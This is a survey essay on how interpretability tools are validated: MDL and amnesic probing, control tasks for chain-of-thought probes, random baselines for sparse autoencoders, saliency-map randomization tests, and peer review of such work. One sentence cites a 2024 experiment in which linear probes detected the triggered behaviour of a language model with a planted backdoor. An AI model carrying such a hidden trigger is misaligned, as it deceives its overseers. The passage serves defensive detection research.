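### Measuring the effort a probe needs

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of how easily a probe learns. Suppose Alice knows the tags for a set of sentences and Bob has only the network's vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely tags, each one takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag probability p, the tag takes only −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

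Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the method has to charge for training one. In the *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags at full price. Both of them train the same probe on those tags, Alice uses it to send the next block more cheaply, and they retrain on everything sent so far:

total bits = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct tag)

Here n₁ is the number of tags in the first block and K is the number of possible tags. The sum covers all later tags, and each p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. If a probe needs many examples to learn the task, more of the tags take many bits to encode. The measure therefore includes Zhang and Bowman's comparison of different amounts of training data.

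Voita and Titov applied it to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Voita and Titov also used a version that includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that add more to the length than they save. On the first layer, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. A small probe was enough for the real task, as Hewitt and Liang had found by adjusting the probe's size by hand.

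These results also bear on the dispute over the layers. With this probe, the layers' accuracy ranking depended on the random seed, which sets the probe's starting weights. One seed gave 97.48 for the first layer and 97.31 for the second, and another gave 97.38 and 97.48. The code lengths were stable and favored the first layer, as originally claimed. However, subtracting the real task's code length from the control's, as selectivity does with accuracy, puts the second layer ahead again, by 602 to 419. So the dispute is mostly about whether to subtract the control. A researcher who wants to know how easily a probe can read parts of speech from a layer has no good reason to subtract it, and the code lengths alone suggest that the first layer is easier to read. Some of that ease may still come from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang suspected.

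### Decodable does not mean used

Even a perfectly selective probe may find information that the network never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. To check whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the network's behavior changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's predictions of words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed from every vector the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For a vector h and a single direction w, the removal is

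h̃ = h − (h · w / w · w) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), removing the part of h that lies along w leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The product of this vector with w is zero, so a probe along w can no longer detect anything. Because removing any direction may do damage, "Amnesic Probing" compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

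| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, random directions removed | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe was 85.1% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them far more than removing random directions did.

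Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for prediction, but their evidence is weak. They removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions instead hurt prediction nearly as much. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% with either kind of removal. They also report no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property, but with only six properties, their test was very unlikely to detect one.

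The result for phrases doesn't prove that BERT ignores them altogether. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy on hidden words slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The main experiment altered only the last layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. As Barez and colleagues note, a network may also have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer. The result is still a good counterexample to the assumption that decodable information must matter to the next step of the computation.

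### Position controls for reasoning traces

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcuts they suspect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as they wrote out their reasoning on 25 tasks. The researchers copied the model's internal state at each step of the reasoning into a run where they had told the model to answer immediately. They labeled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart.

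The probe's average score was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe was always tested on questions it hadn't seen, to keep it from scoring well by memorizing particular questions.

A shortcut remained. States early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by working out how far along the model was. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two controls:

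- The *origin control* gives every state at the same position one fixed random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that early positions keep their higher success rate but nothing else about a state predicts its label.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
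| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The within-position control is the more direct test because it measures how well a probe could score using only position, the suspected shortcut. That score was not very high, and all 50 probes beat it. The Qwen probe on a task about judging causes was the only one to fail the origin control. It scored 0.524 on the real labels and had a selectivity of −0.021. Without the controls, a reader could still have dismissed that probe for its low score, but couldn't have known how much of the other 49 probes' scores came from position.

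The controls don't rule out every simple cue. The states come from late layers, where a network is close to producing its next word, so the probe may partly detect that the model is about to output an answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested whether the difference between recovering and failed states affects what the model does. For each question, they turned the model's state toward the average recovering state and partly away from the average failed one. Llama's accuracy when answering immediately rose from 46% to 85%, and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Turning the state toward the failed average instead lowered accuracy to 9% for Llama and 16% for Qwen. This is good evidence that the difference affects the models' answers, though labelling the states requires the correct answer. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task didn't help.

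This combination of a simple probe, a control and an intervention is close to what Barez and colleagues now recommend. They regard a probe mainly as a source of hypotheses, but make an exception for detection. They cite a 2024 experiment in which linear probes detected the triggered behavior of a language model with a planted backdoor, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale. A detector that works is useful even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads.

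### Which claims held up

The critics showed that high accuracy doesn't prove a network learned a property, because a probe can reach nearly the same accuracy on a random network. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the network uses the property, as the phrase boundaries demonstrate. The critics also refuted the common assumption that dropout prevents a probe from memorizing the answer.

Claims about which layer best encodes parts of speech still hold, but in a weaker form. The first layer of ELMo probably makes parts of speech easier to extract, but the margin in accuracy is small, and word identity may account for part of it. Earlier work on translation networks also found that the first layer was better than the second for parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman saw the same pattern in a network with random weights, where the first layer scored 93.7% and the second 90.5%. The finding still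 describes where the information is, but it is no longer good evidence that translation training puts it there.

Comparisons between networks that used the same probe held up better. Zhang and Bowman found that networks trained on language modeling learned more about parts of speech than networks trained on translation, with probe accuracies of 96.6% and 96.0% after training on the same five million sentences. When they cut the probe's data to 1%, the accuracies fell to 94.0% and 92.9%, so the gap grew. If memorization had produced the gap, one would expect it to shrink.

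The broader claim that trained language models make grammatical information more accessible also held up. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe found 89.7% of dependency edges from ELMo's first layer and 79.9% from the untrained layers. Voita and Titov reran seven of the tasks, including semantic roles and named entities, that Tenney and colleagues had used to study what networks learn from context. With the online code, both of ELMo's layers beat their random counterparts on all seven. With the code that also counts the probe's weights, the only exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the code was 56.8 thousand bits long for ELMo's second layer and 54.3 thousand for the random one.

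## The same failure in sparse autoencoder scores

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find properties that, unlike a probe's target, nobody chose in advance. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, they were applying SAEs to language models with billions of parameters. Two groups have since compared the usual SAE scores with those of random baselines, which often scored nearly as well.

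### How researchers train and score a sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers x, called an activation. Many researchers think that a model fits more concepts into this list than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z that is almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds x from z:

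z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices to bring x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. The original design does this by penalizing the total size of z:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

A later design, TopK, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Neither design rewards a feature for making sense to a person or for playing a part in the model's computation, so researchers check the result with separate scores:

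- *Explained variance* measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always returning the average activation.
- *Sparse probing* takes the one feature, or the few features, that best separate texts with a given concept from texts without it, and measures a probe's accuracy using only those.
- *Causal editing* swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French.
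- *Automatic scoring* uses a language model to read passages where a feature is active and write a description, such as "sentiment terms". A language model then gets the description and some new passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

A high automatic score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that training put the feature there.

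### Similar scores for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the 2018 weight test to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

- the trained model
- a copy with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping each weight matrix's original mean and variance
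- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings at the input and output
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word never looked the same twice

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features picked at random from each SAE. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance was also similar in many settings. The randomized versions did relatively worse on the smallest models.

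One feature from layer 20 of a randomized model illustrates the kind of feature that can score well. Its top passages mentioned Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The feature just responds to the token "Stark", but Llama described it as being about people or entities with authority over something. Features like this are usually easy to describe, because naming the token is enough to predict nearly every activation.

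Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomized models when they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and about 1.39 for one that responds equally to four. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as features became less tied to single tokens, but stayed low in the randomized models. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, since the noise control had the highest of all. But only the trained models had features that responded to a wide variety of tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

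The average automatic score did not reflect this difference. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with a far smaller dictionary and only four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAE, but its automatic scores were also similar.

### What a random network contains

A random network may have real structure for an SAE to find. The word "Stark" always enters it as the same vector, and the random layers always apply the same operations, so the word can remain recognizable many layers later. Heap and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz + noise, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

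Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE that recovers these directions has described the random network correctly. The noise control gives each word a new vector every time, which removes this structure and explains why its scores collapsed. Random networks may also add structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, the output was easier to rebuild from a few features than the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

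This is a good defense of SAEs, but it doesn't rescue a high automatic score as evidence of what a model learned.

Two earlier studies cited by Heap and colleagues did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found clearly different automatic scores for trained and random single-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Chess is probably a harder test to pass with single-token features, because where the pieces stand depends on the whole game so far, not just the last move.

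### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- *Frozen Decoder*: the features' directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- *Frozen Encoder*: the encoder's weights are random and never change, so chance decides what each feature responds to. Only the activation threshold and the decoder train.
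- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

In their summary, the baselines score 0.87 on automatic scoring, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The table gives averages over three training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with about 160 features active per token.

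| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline comes close on every measure. The Frozen Decoder scores nearly as well as the fully trained SAEs on one-feature probing but much worse on causal editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues also tested another layer of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong. But the gaps are still small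 for scores that researchers had treated as evidence of learned features.

The scores are close partly because automatic scoring and sparse probing depend on *when* a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the baselines leave the encoder free to train. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on automatic scoring, where guessing gives 0.5. Automatic scoring therefore does respond to randomizing the encoder, which is the part it measures.

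Explained variance can be fairly high without any learned directions. An activation in Gemma has 2,304 numbers, and the SAE has 73,728 features. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given activation, but the best 160 out of 73,728 average about 0.065, so each captures roughly 0.4% of the variance. Allowing for overlap, the 160 together should capture a little over 40%. Korznikov and colleagues measured 43% with completely random directions. The same estimate for Llama gives about 30%, and they measured 27%. The Frozen Decoder in the table did better than completely random directions because they drew its directions to resemble the spread of real activations, which contains some information about the model.

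The causal editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One Frozen Decoder on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The close editing scores on Llama, and on the later Gemma layer, where all scores fell between 0.49 and 0.52, therefore provide almost no evidence for either side.

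### How much the soft-frozen version learns

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the most striking result but is the least random baseline. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given concept, so the constraint still allows a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that this baseline can represent a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but that figure applies only to exact alignment.

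Tightening the limit to 0.95 left a learned part of about 0.31. The one-feature probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. This weakens the objection, though the encoder was still free to learn.

They chose this baseline because they suspected that ordinary SAEs barely move from their random initialization. After 5% of training, one SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions had changed little. Their reported measurements of direction cover only the first 10% of training.

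Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which provides evidence against that suspicion. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. If directions had stayed within the soft-frozen limit, features from separate runs could have shared little beyond their learned parts, and their cosine would have been about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). The directions in these SAEs must therefore have moved much further than the limit allows, at least on GPT-2.

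When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic scores could still be high. Stability therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones where automatic scores don't. In the trained network, removing stable features damaged next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A feature could still reappear in every run without the model using it, so stability is better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof that the model uses a feature.

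### Whether autoencoders find the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of activity.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic version, some directions appeared in about one in 16 activations and others in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

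This is evidence against the tool as well as the score, because three popular designs failed at the task they were built for. TopK succeeded in the simple setting, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues call its advantage an artifact of that setting, because frozen versions of TopK also scored well on real activations. That doesn't follow, because if the scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the right features, similar scores for frozen and trained versions can't show that TopK failed to find them.

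Some scores are weaker than others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six scores in SAEBench, a standard test suite that Chanin had helped to build. One ranked a perfect sparse autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones on artificial data. Sparse probing did better. On tasks that combined several artificial features, its rank correlation with true quality was 0.55 using one feature and 0.82 using 16.

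Chanin also reran the tests on a single SAE to measure their noise. For one-feature probing, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to mean much, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. For five features the threshold is 0.012, and the gap in the Gemma results was 0.05, so the more precise test separated the trained SAE from its baselines more clearly. Automatic scoring was also fairly steady, with a threshold of 0.016, but Chanin could not compare it with true quality because artificial features have no associated words to describe.

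Other researchers have started using random dictionaries as baselines, and trained SAEs often beat them. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to numerical descriptions of the Earth's surface. With 16 active features, the trained SAE left 8.4% of the variance unexplained on one dataset, compared with 47% for the Frozen Decoder. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which makes predictions about clinical trials, had more mixed results. The SAE's features had verified names much more often than those of a random dictionary, but its accuracy in predicting trial completion was 1.8 points higher, which was within the margin of error.

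### A failed score and a failed tool

Guided Backpropagation failed as a tool for explaining a network's choice because its maps stayed nearly the same when the upper layers were random. The SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained did respond to randomization. Their features were more tied to single tokens in random networks, although the average score stayed the same. The paper's revised title makes this distinction clearer by focusing on the metrics, whereas the first version, posted in January 2025, was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general.

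Better scores could help researchers tell good SAEs from bad ones, whereas a better way of scoring saliency maps would not make Guided Backpropagation depend on the upper layers. But it is still unclear whether SAEs find a model's real features, because the high scores were much of the evidence that they do.

The mistake has a similar source in both cases. An image has edges and a text has repeated words, and both can survive a pass through random weights. A person who sees a dog's outline, or a neat description of a feature, can easily credit the network with something that was already in the input. SAEs add a complication because they have their own weights. A researcher has to train a new SAE for each random network, and that SAE can adapt to whatever structure is there. Researchers can also randomize the SAE's own weights, as Korznikov and colleagues did, a check that has no equivalent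 for gradient maps. Both baselines have closer precedents in the probe studies, where researchers randomized either the network or the labels.

### Where the papers appeared

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* was a poster at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is listed on the 2026 website of ICML, another main conference, with no indication of whether it was in the main conference or a workshop. A workshop seems more likely because the revised manuscript includes the checklist for NeurIPS submissions. The papers by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Chanin were posted as preprints.

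The tested work appeared in a similar mix of venues. Anthropic published the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues on its own website. ICLR accepted another founding SAE paper in 2024 and the TopK paper in 2025, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two of the designs that did badly on artificial data, were released as preprints. Most of the scoring methods had been peer reviewed. ICML accepted both SAEBench and the automatic scoring method in 2025, and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published the causal editing test in 2024.

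## What acceptance at a venue had and had not tested

Researchers have tested whether the maps from thirteen of the best-known saliency methods, released between 2013 and 2019, depend on a network's upper layers. Only two of the nine methods that appeared in main conference proceedings or journals clearly pass, while two of the four that appeared as workshop papers or preprints pass. In this small sample, acceptance at a more demanding venue did not help readers find the methods that use the whole network.

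### Thirteen methods and their venues

ECCV and ICCV are leading computer vision conferences. The table lists the main reasons each original paper gave for trusting its maps. The last column shows what happened when researchers randomized the upper layers. These results come mostly from Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues.

| Method | Venue | Kind | Evidence in the original paper | Later result |
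|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ICLR 2014 | Workshop | Pictures, a contest score for locating objects | Pass |
| DeconvNet | ECCV 2014 | Main | Pictures, a redesign that made a network more accurate | Fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | ICLR 2015 | Workshop | Sharper pictures | Fail |
| LRP | *PLoS ONE* 2015 | Journal | Scores add up, altering high-scoring pixels changes the output | Depends on the rule |
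| Excitation Backprop | ECCV 2016 | Main | Finding objects in photographs | Fail |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | *Pattern Recognition* 2017 | Journal | A derivation, scores that add up and are never negative | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | ICCV 2017 | Main | Agreement with a covering test, user studies | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | ICCV 2017, same paper | Main | Agreement with a covering test, user studies | Fail, at least in its fine detail |
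| Integrated Gradients | ICML 2017 | Main | Axioms, pictures | Split |
| DeepLIFT | ICML 2017 | Main | Turning one digit into another, simulated DNA | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 2017 | Preprint | Pictures | Pass |
| PatternAttribution | ICLR 2018 | Main | Theory for linear models, comparisons on deep networks | Fail |
| RectGrad | 2019 | Preprint | Comparisons with other methods on photographs | Fail |

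Sorted by kind of venue, the results are:

| Kind of venue | Pass | Split or depends on the rule | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main proceedings | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Journal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Workshop or preprint | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These results are not good evidence that lighter review works better. If the 13 results were assigned to the methods at random, the workshop papers and preprints would get at least two of the four passes about 35% of the time. The verdicts are also open to dispute. If Integrated Gradients and LRP were counted as passes, the main proceedings and journals would have four passes out of nine, close to the two out of four for the workshop papers and preprints.

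The seven failures aren't independent either, because they come from about three ideas. DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and Guided Grad-CAM all clip negative signals, and Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop share the z⁺ rule. The methods that clip appeared at a main conference, at a workshop and on a preprint server.

A larger problem is that the count includes no rejected methods. Suppose that three in ten accepted methods are faithful. Acceptance would be a good sign if only one in ten rejected methods were faithful, and a bad sign if half were. Nobody has collected and tested a sample of rejected saliency methods, so the table can't show whether acceptance is a sign of faithfulness. The table also contains only methods that became popular enough for someone to test.

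### Two methods from one submission

Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM make a cleaner comparison because they appeared in the same paper, with the same authors, networks and reviewers. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but Guided Grad-CAM failed it.

The evidence in the paper by Selvaraju and colleagues gave reviewers no reason to distinguish Grad-CAM from Guided Grad-CAM, which later failed randomization checks. In the paper's occlusion test, Guided Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.261, very slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.254.

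With the 2018 bug fixed, Guided Grad-CAM would probably fail only in its fine lines, but those lines are the only reason to use it instead of plain Grad-CAM.

Reviewers decide whether to accept a paper as a whole, so acceptance does not mean they endorsed every method in it. This paper had enough in it to deserve acceptance whatever one thinks of Guided Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM passed the randomization checks, but Sarpong and Commey describe its result as partial. They note that averaging the gradient over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, can produce saliency maps that don't faithfully reflect the prediction. A later variant, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging.

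### What the original evidence could have caught

Most of the evidence in these papers could not have shown that a map did not depend on the upper layers. Adebayo and colleagues observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency methods. An attractive picture was the main evidence for several entries in the table.

Tests of whether a map finds the object are more objective, but a method that fails randomization checks can still do well on them. *Hidden Monotonicity*, the 2026 paper that introduced SplitLRP, includes such a test on 566 photographs. With VGG-16, the highest-scoring pixel in Guided Backpropagation's maps fell on the object about 88% of the time, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for random maps. The paper drew the Guided Backpropagation maps at layers chosen for good results. A reviewer in 2015 who demanded this test would probably have become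 more confident in Guided Backpropagation.

Mathematical arguments had a different gap. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2018) began with a good criticism of earlier methods. A method that explains neural networks should explain linear models correctly, since a linear model is a very simple neural network, but the paper showed that LRP, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet don't do this when the input contains noise.

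Suppose one input is a signal plus noise, a second input is the noise alone, and a model subtracts the second from the first to recover the signal. The weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map gives both inputs equal importance, although the second contains no signal. PatternAttribution estimates the signal's direction from the data as (1, 0) and attributes the output entirely to the first input.

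*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, which ICLR accepted in its conference track, describes its methods as theoretically sound for linear models and says that they improve explanations of deep networks. A linear model has only one layer, so no proof about linear models can show whether a method ignores the later layers of a deep network. PatternAttribution, one of those methods, did ignore the later layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

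A simple check, making maps for two different classes from the same photograph, would have caught many of these failures. Zhang and colleagues did this in the Excitation Backprop paper and reported that the map for "elephant" highlighted the zebra. Sixt and colleagues list six works from 2017 to 2019 that reported a modified backpropagation method responding too little to the class. Those works mostly proposed ways to make the maps more sensitive, without finding the correct cause.

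Gu, Yang and Tresp, for example, published a fix for LRP at the Asian Conference on Computer Vision in 2018. They thought the problem arose because the backward pass left out information about which units were active and which positions max-pooling had selected. Their fix was to subtract a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues found that the missing information was not the cause and that the subtraction did not fix the underlying problem. The reviewed literature therefore contained the symptom, a wrong diagnosis and an inadequate fix before anyone published the right explanation.

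Computing power was not much of an obstacle, since Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments in about a day on one machine with two graphics cards. The earlier papers did not routinely include such a check. Probing research had a similar gap, since the claim that ELMo's first layer is best for parts of speech was published without a control task.

Meanwhile, other researchers were using the methods, and by 2019 they had applied LRP to brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis and of people with Alzheimer's disease. A medical researcher who relied on the methods' publication record would not have learned that some LRP rules could offer little more than local detail.

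### How the early critiques fared

The critiques of saliency methods came out in much the same mix of venues as the methods.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a test called *input invariance*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They kept the weights and changed only the first layer's biases, to cancel the shift:

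b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Here m is the shift and w holds a neuron's weights. With one pixel, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, a pixel value of 0.5 gives the neuron an input of 1. A shift of −1 changes the pixel to −0.5 and the bias to 2, so the input is still 1. Because the two networks behave identically, the researchers argued that their saliency maps should match.

The gradient is 2 for both networks, so the plain gradient passes. Gradient times input fails because it gives 1 for the first network and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients passed this test when its reference was a black image, which shifts along with the data, but failed when the reference was always zero. The researchers then chose a different shift that made some maps of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution resisted this.

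Guided Backpropagation necessarily passed the original test because the two networks have the same weights and the same active units. PatternAttribution passed because it uses how the data vary, which a constant shift doesn't affect. So two methods that ignore the upper layers passed one of the first published stress tests for saliency maps. Kindermans had also led the work on PatternAttribution, which may have influenced the choice of test but doesn't affect the algebra.

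Kindermans and colleagues presented the critique at a workshop of NeurIPS (then called NIPS) in 2017 and published it as a book chapter in 2019.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) studied how much a slight change to the input can alter an explanation. Attacks of this kind shift the saliency map to other parts of the image without visibly changing the image or changing the network's prediction. They submitted the work to ICLR 2018, and AAAI, a large general AI conference, published it in 2019.

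The other early critiques appeared in main conference proceedings. ICML published the analysis of Guided Backpropagation by Nie and colleagues in 2018. NeurIPS published the randomization tests that year and the remove-and-retrain benchmark by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, a year after its first preprint. Reviewers at these conferences accepted work that undermined methods their own venues had published.

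### Three reviews of the 2018 paper

In the published reviews of Adebayo and colleagues' paper, the first of three reviewers gave it a 7. The second placed it marginally below acceptance, mainly because the paper relied on pictures where simple measurements were possible and didn't explain its results well enough. The third raised their score to 8 after the authors added more methods and some results on ImageNet.

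The reviewers asked several questions that took other researchers years to answer:

- The first reviewer asked what would happen if the researchers randomized the layers from the input upward. Hedström and colleagues reported that experiment in 2024.
- The same reviewer asked about LRP and DeepLIFT, which turned out to behave quite differently from each other in the 2020 study by Sixt and colleagues.
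- The first reviewer also wanted to know whether people would draw correct conclusions from the maps. Adebayo and other colleagues published a user study in 2020.
- The third reviewer asked whether the results agreed with tests that mask parts of the image. They often don't.

The third reviewer also asked for methods designed to overcome the weaknesses of gradients, and named PatternNet, the companion of PatternAttribution, as one with a good theoretical foundation. In the 2020 experiments, PatternNet was among the methods that lost information about the upper layers fastest. The request was good, though the reviewer seems to have expected PatternNet to do better.

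The reviewers were therefore good at spotting what was missing but less able to make sure that the rest was correct. The first reviewer asked whether the Guided Backpropagation code was right, and the paper still came out with a bug in it. Reviewers seldom have the time to run the code and check.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) proposed a saliency method that adds noise to a network's internal activations to find which locations can lose information without changing the prediction. ICLR accepted the paper for an oral presentation, which only a small share of papers receive. During the review, an anonymous reviewer encouraged the authors to report results on the randomization tests, which eventually led to the discovery of the bug.

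Sixt and colleagues thank this reviewer in their acknowledgments and call the request the starting point of their own paper, in which they explained the failures of modified backpropagation and confirmed the 2018 bug. This is the best example of peer review working in this history, but it came five years after *PLoS ONE* published LRP and depended on a reviewer who knew about the 2018 tests and asked for them.

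### How consistent reviewers are

NeurIPS has twice measured how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

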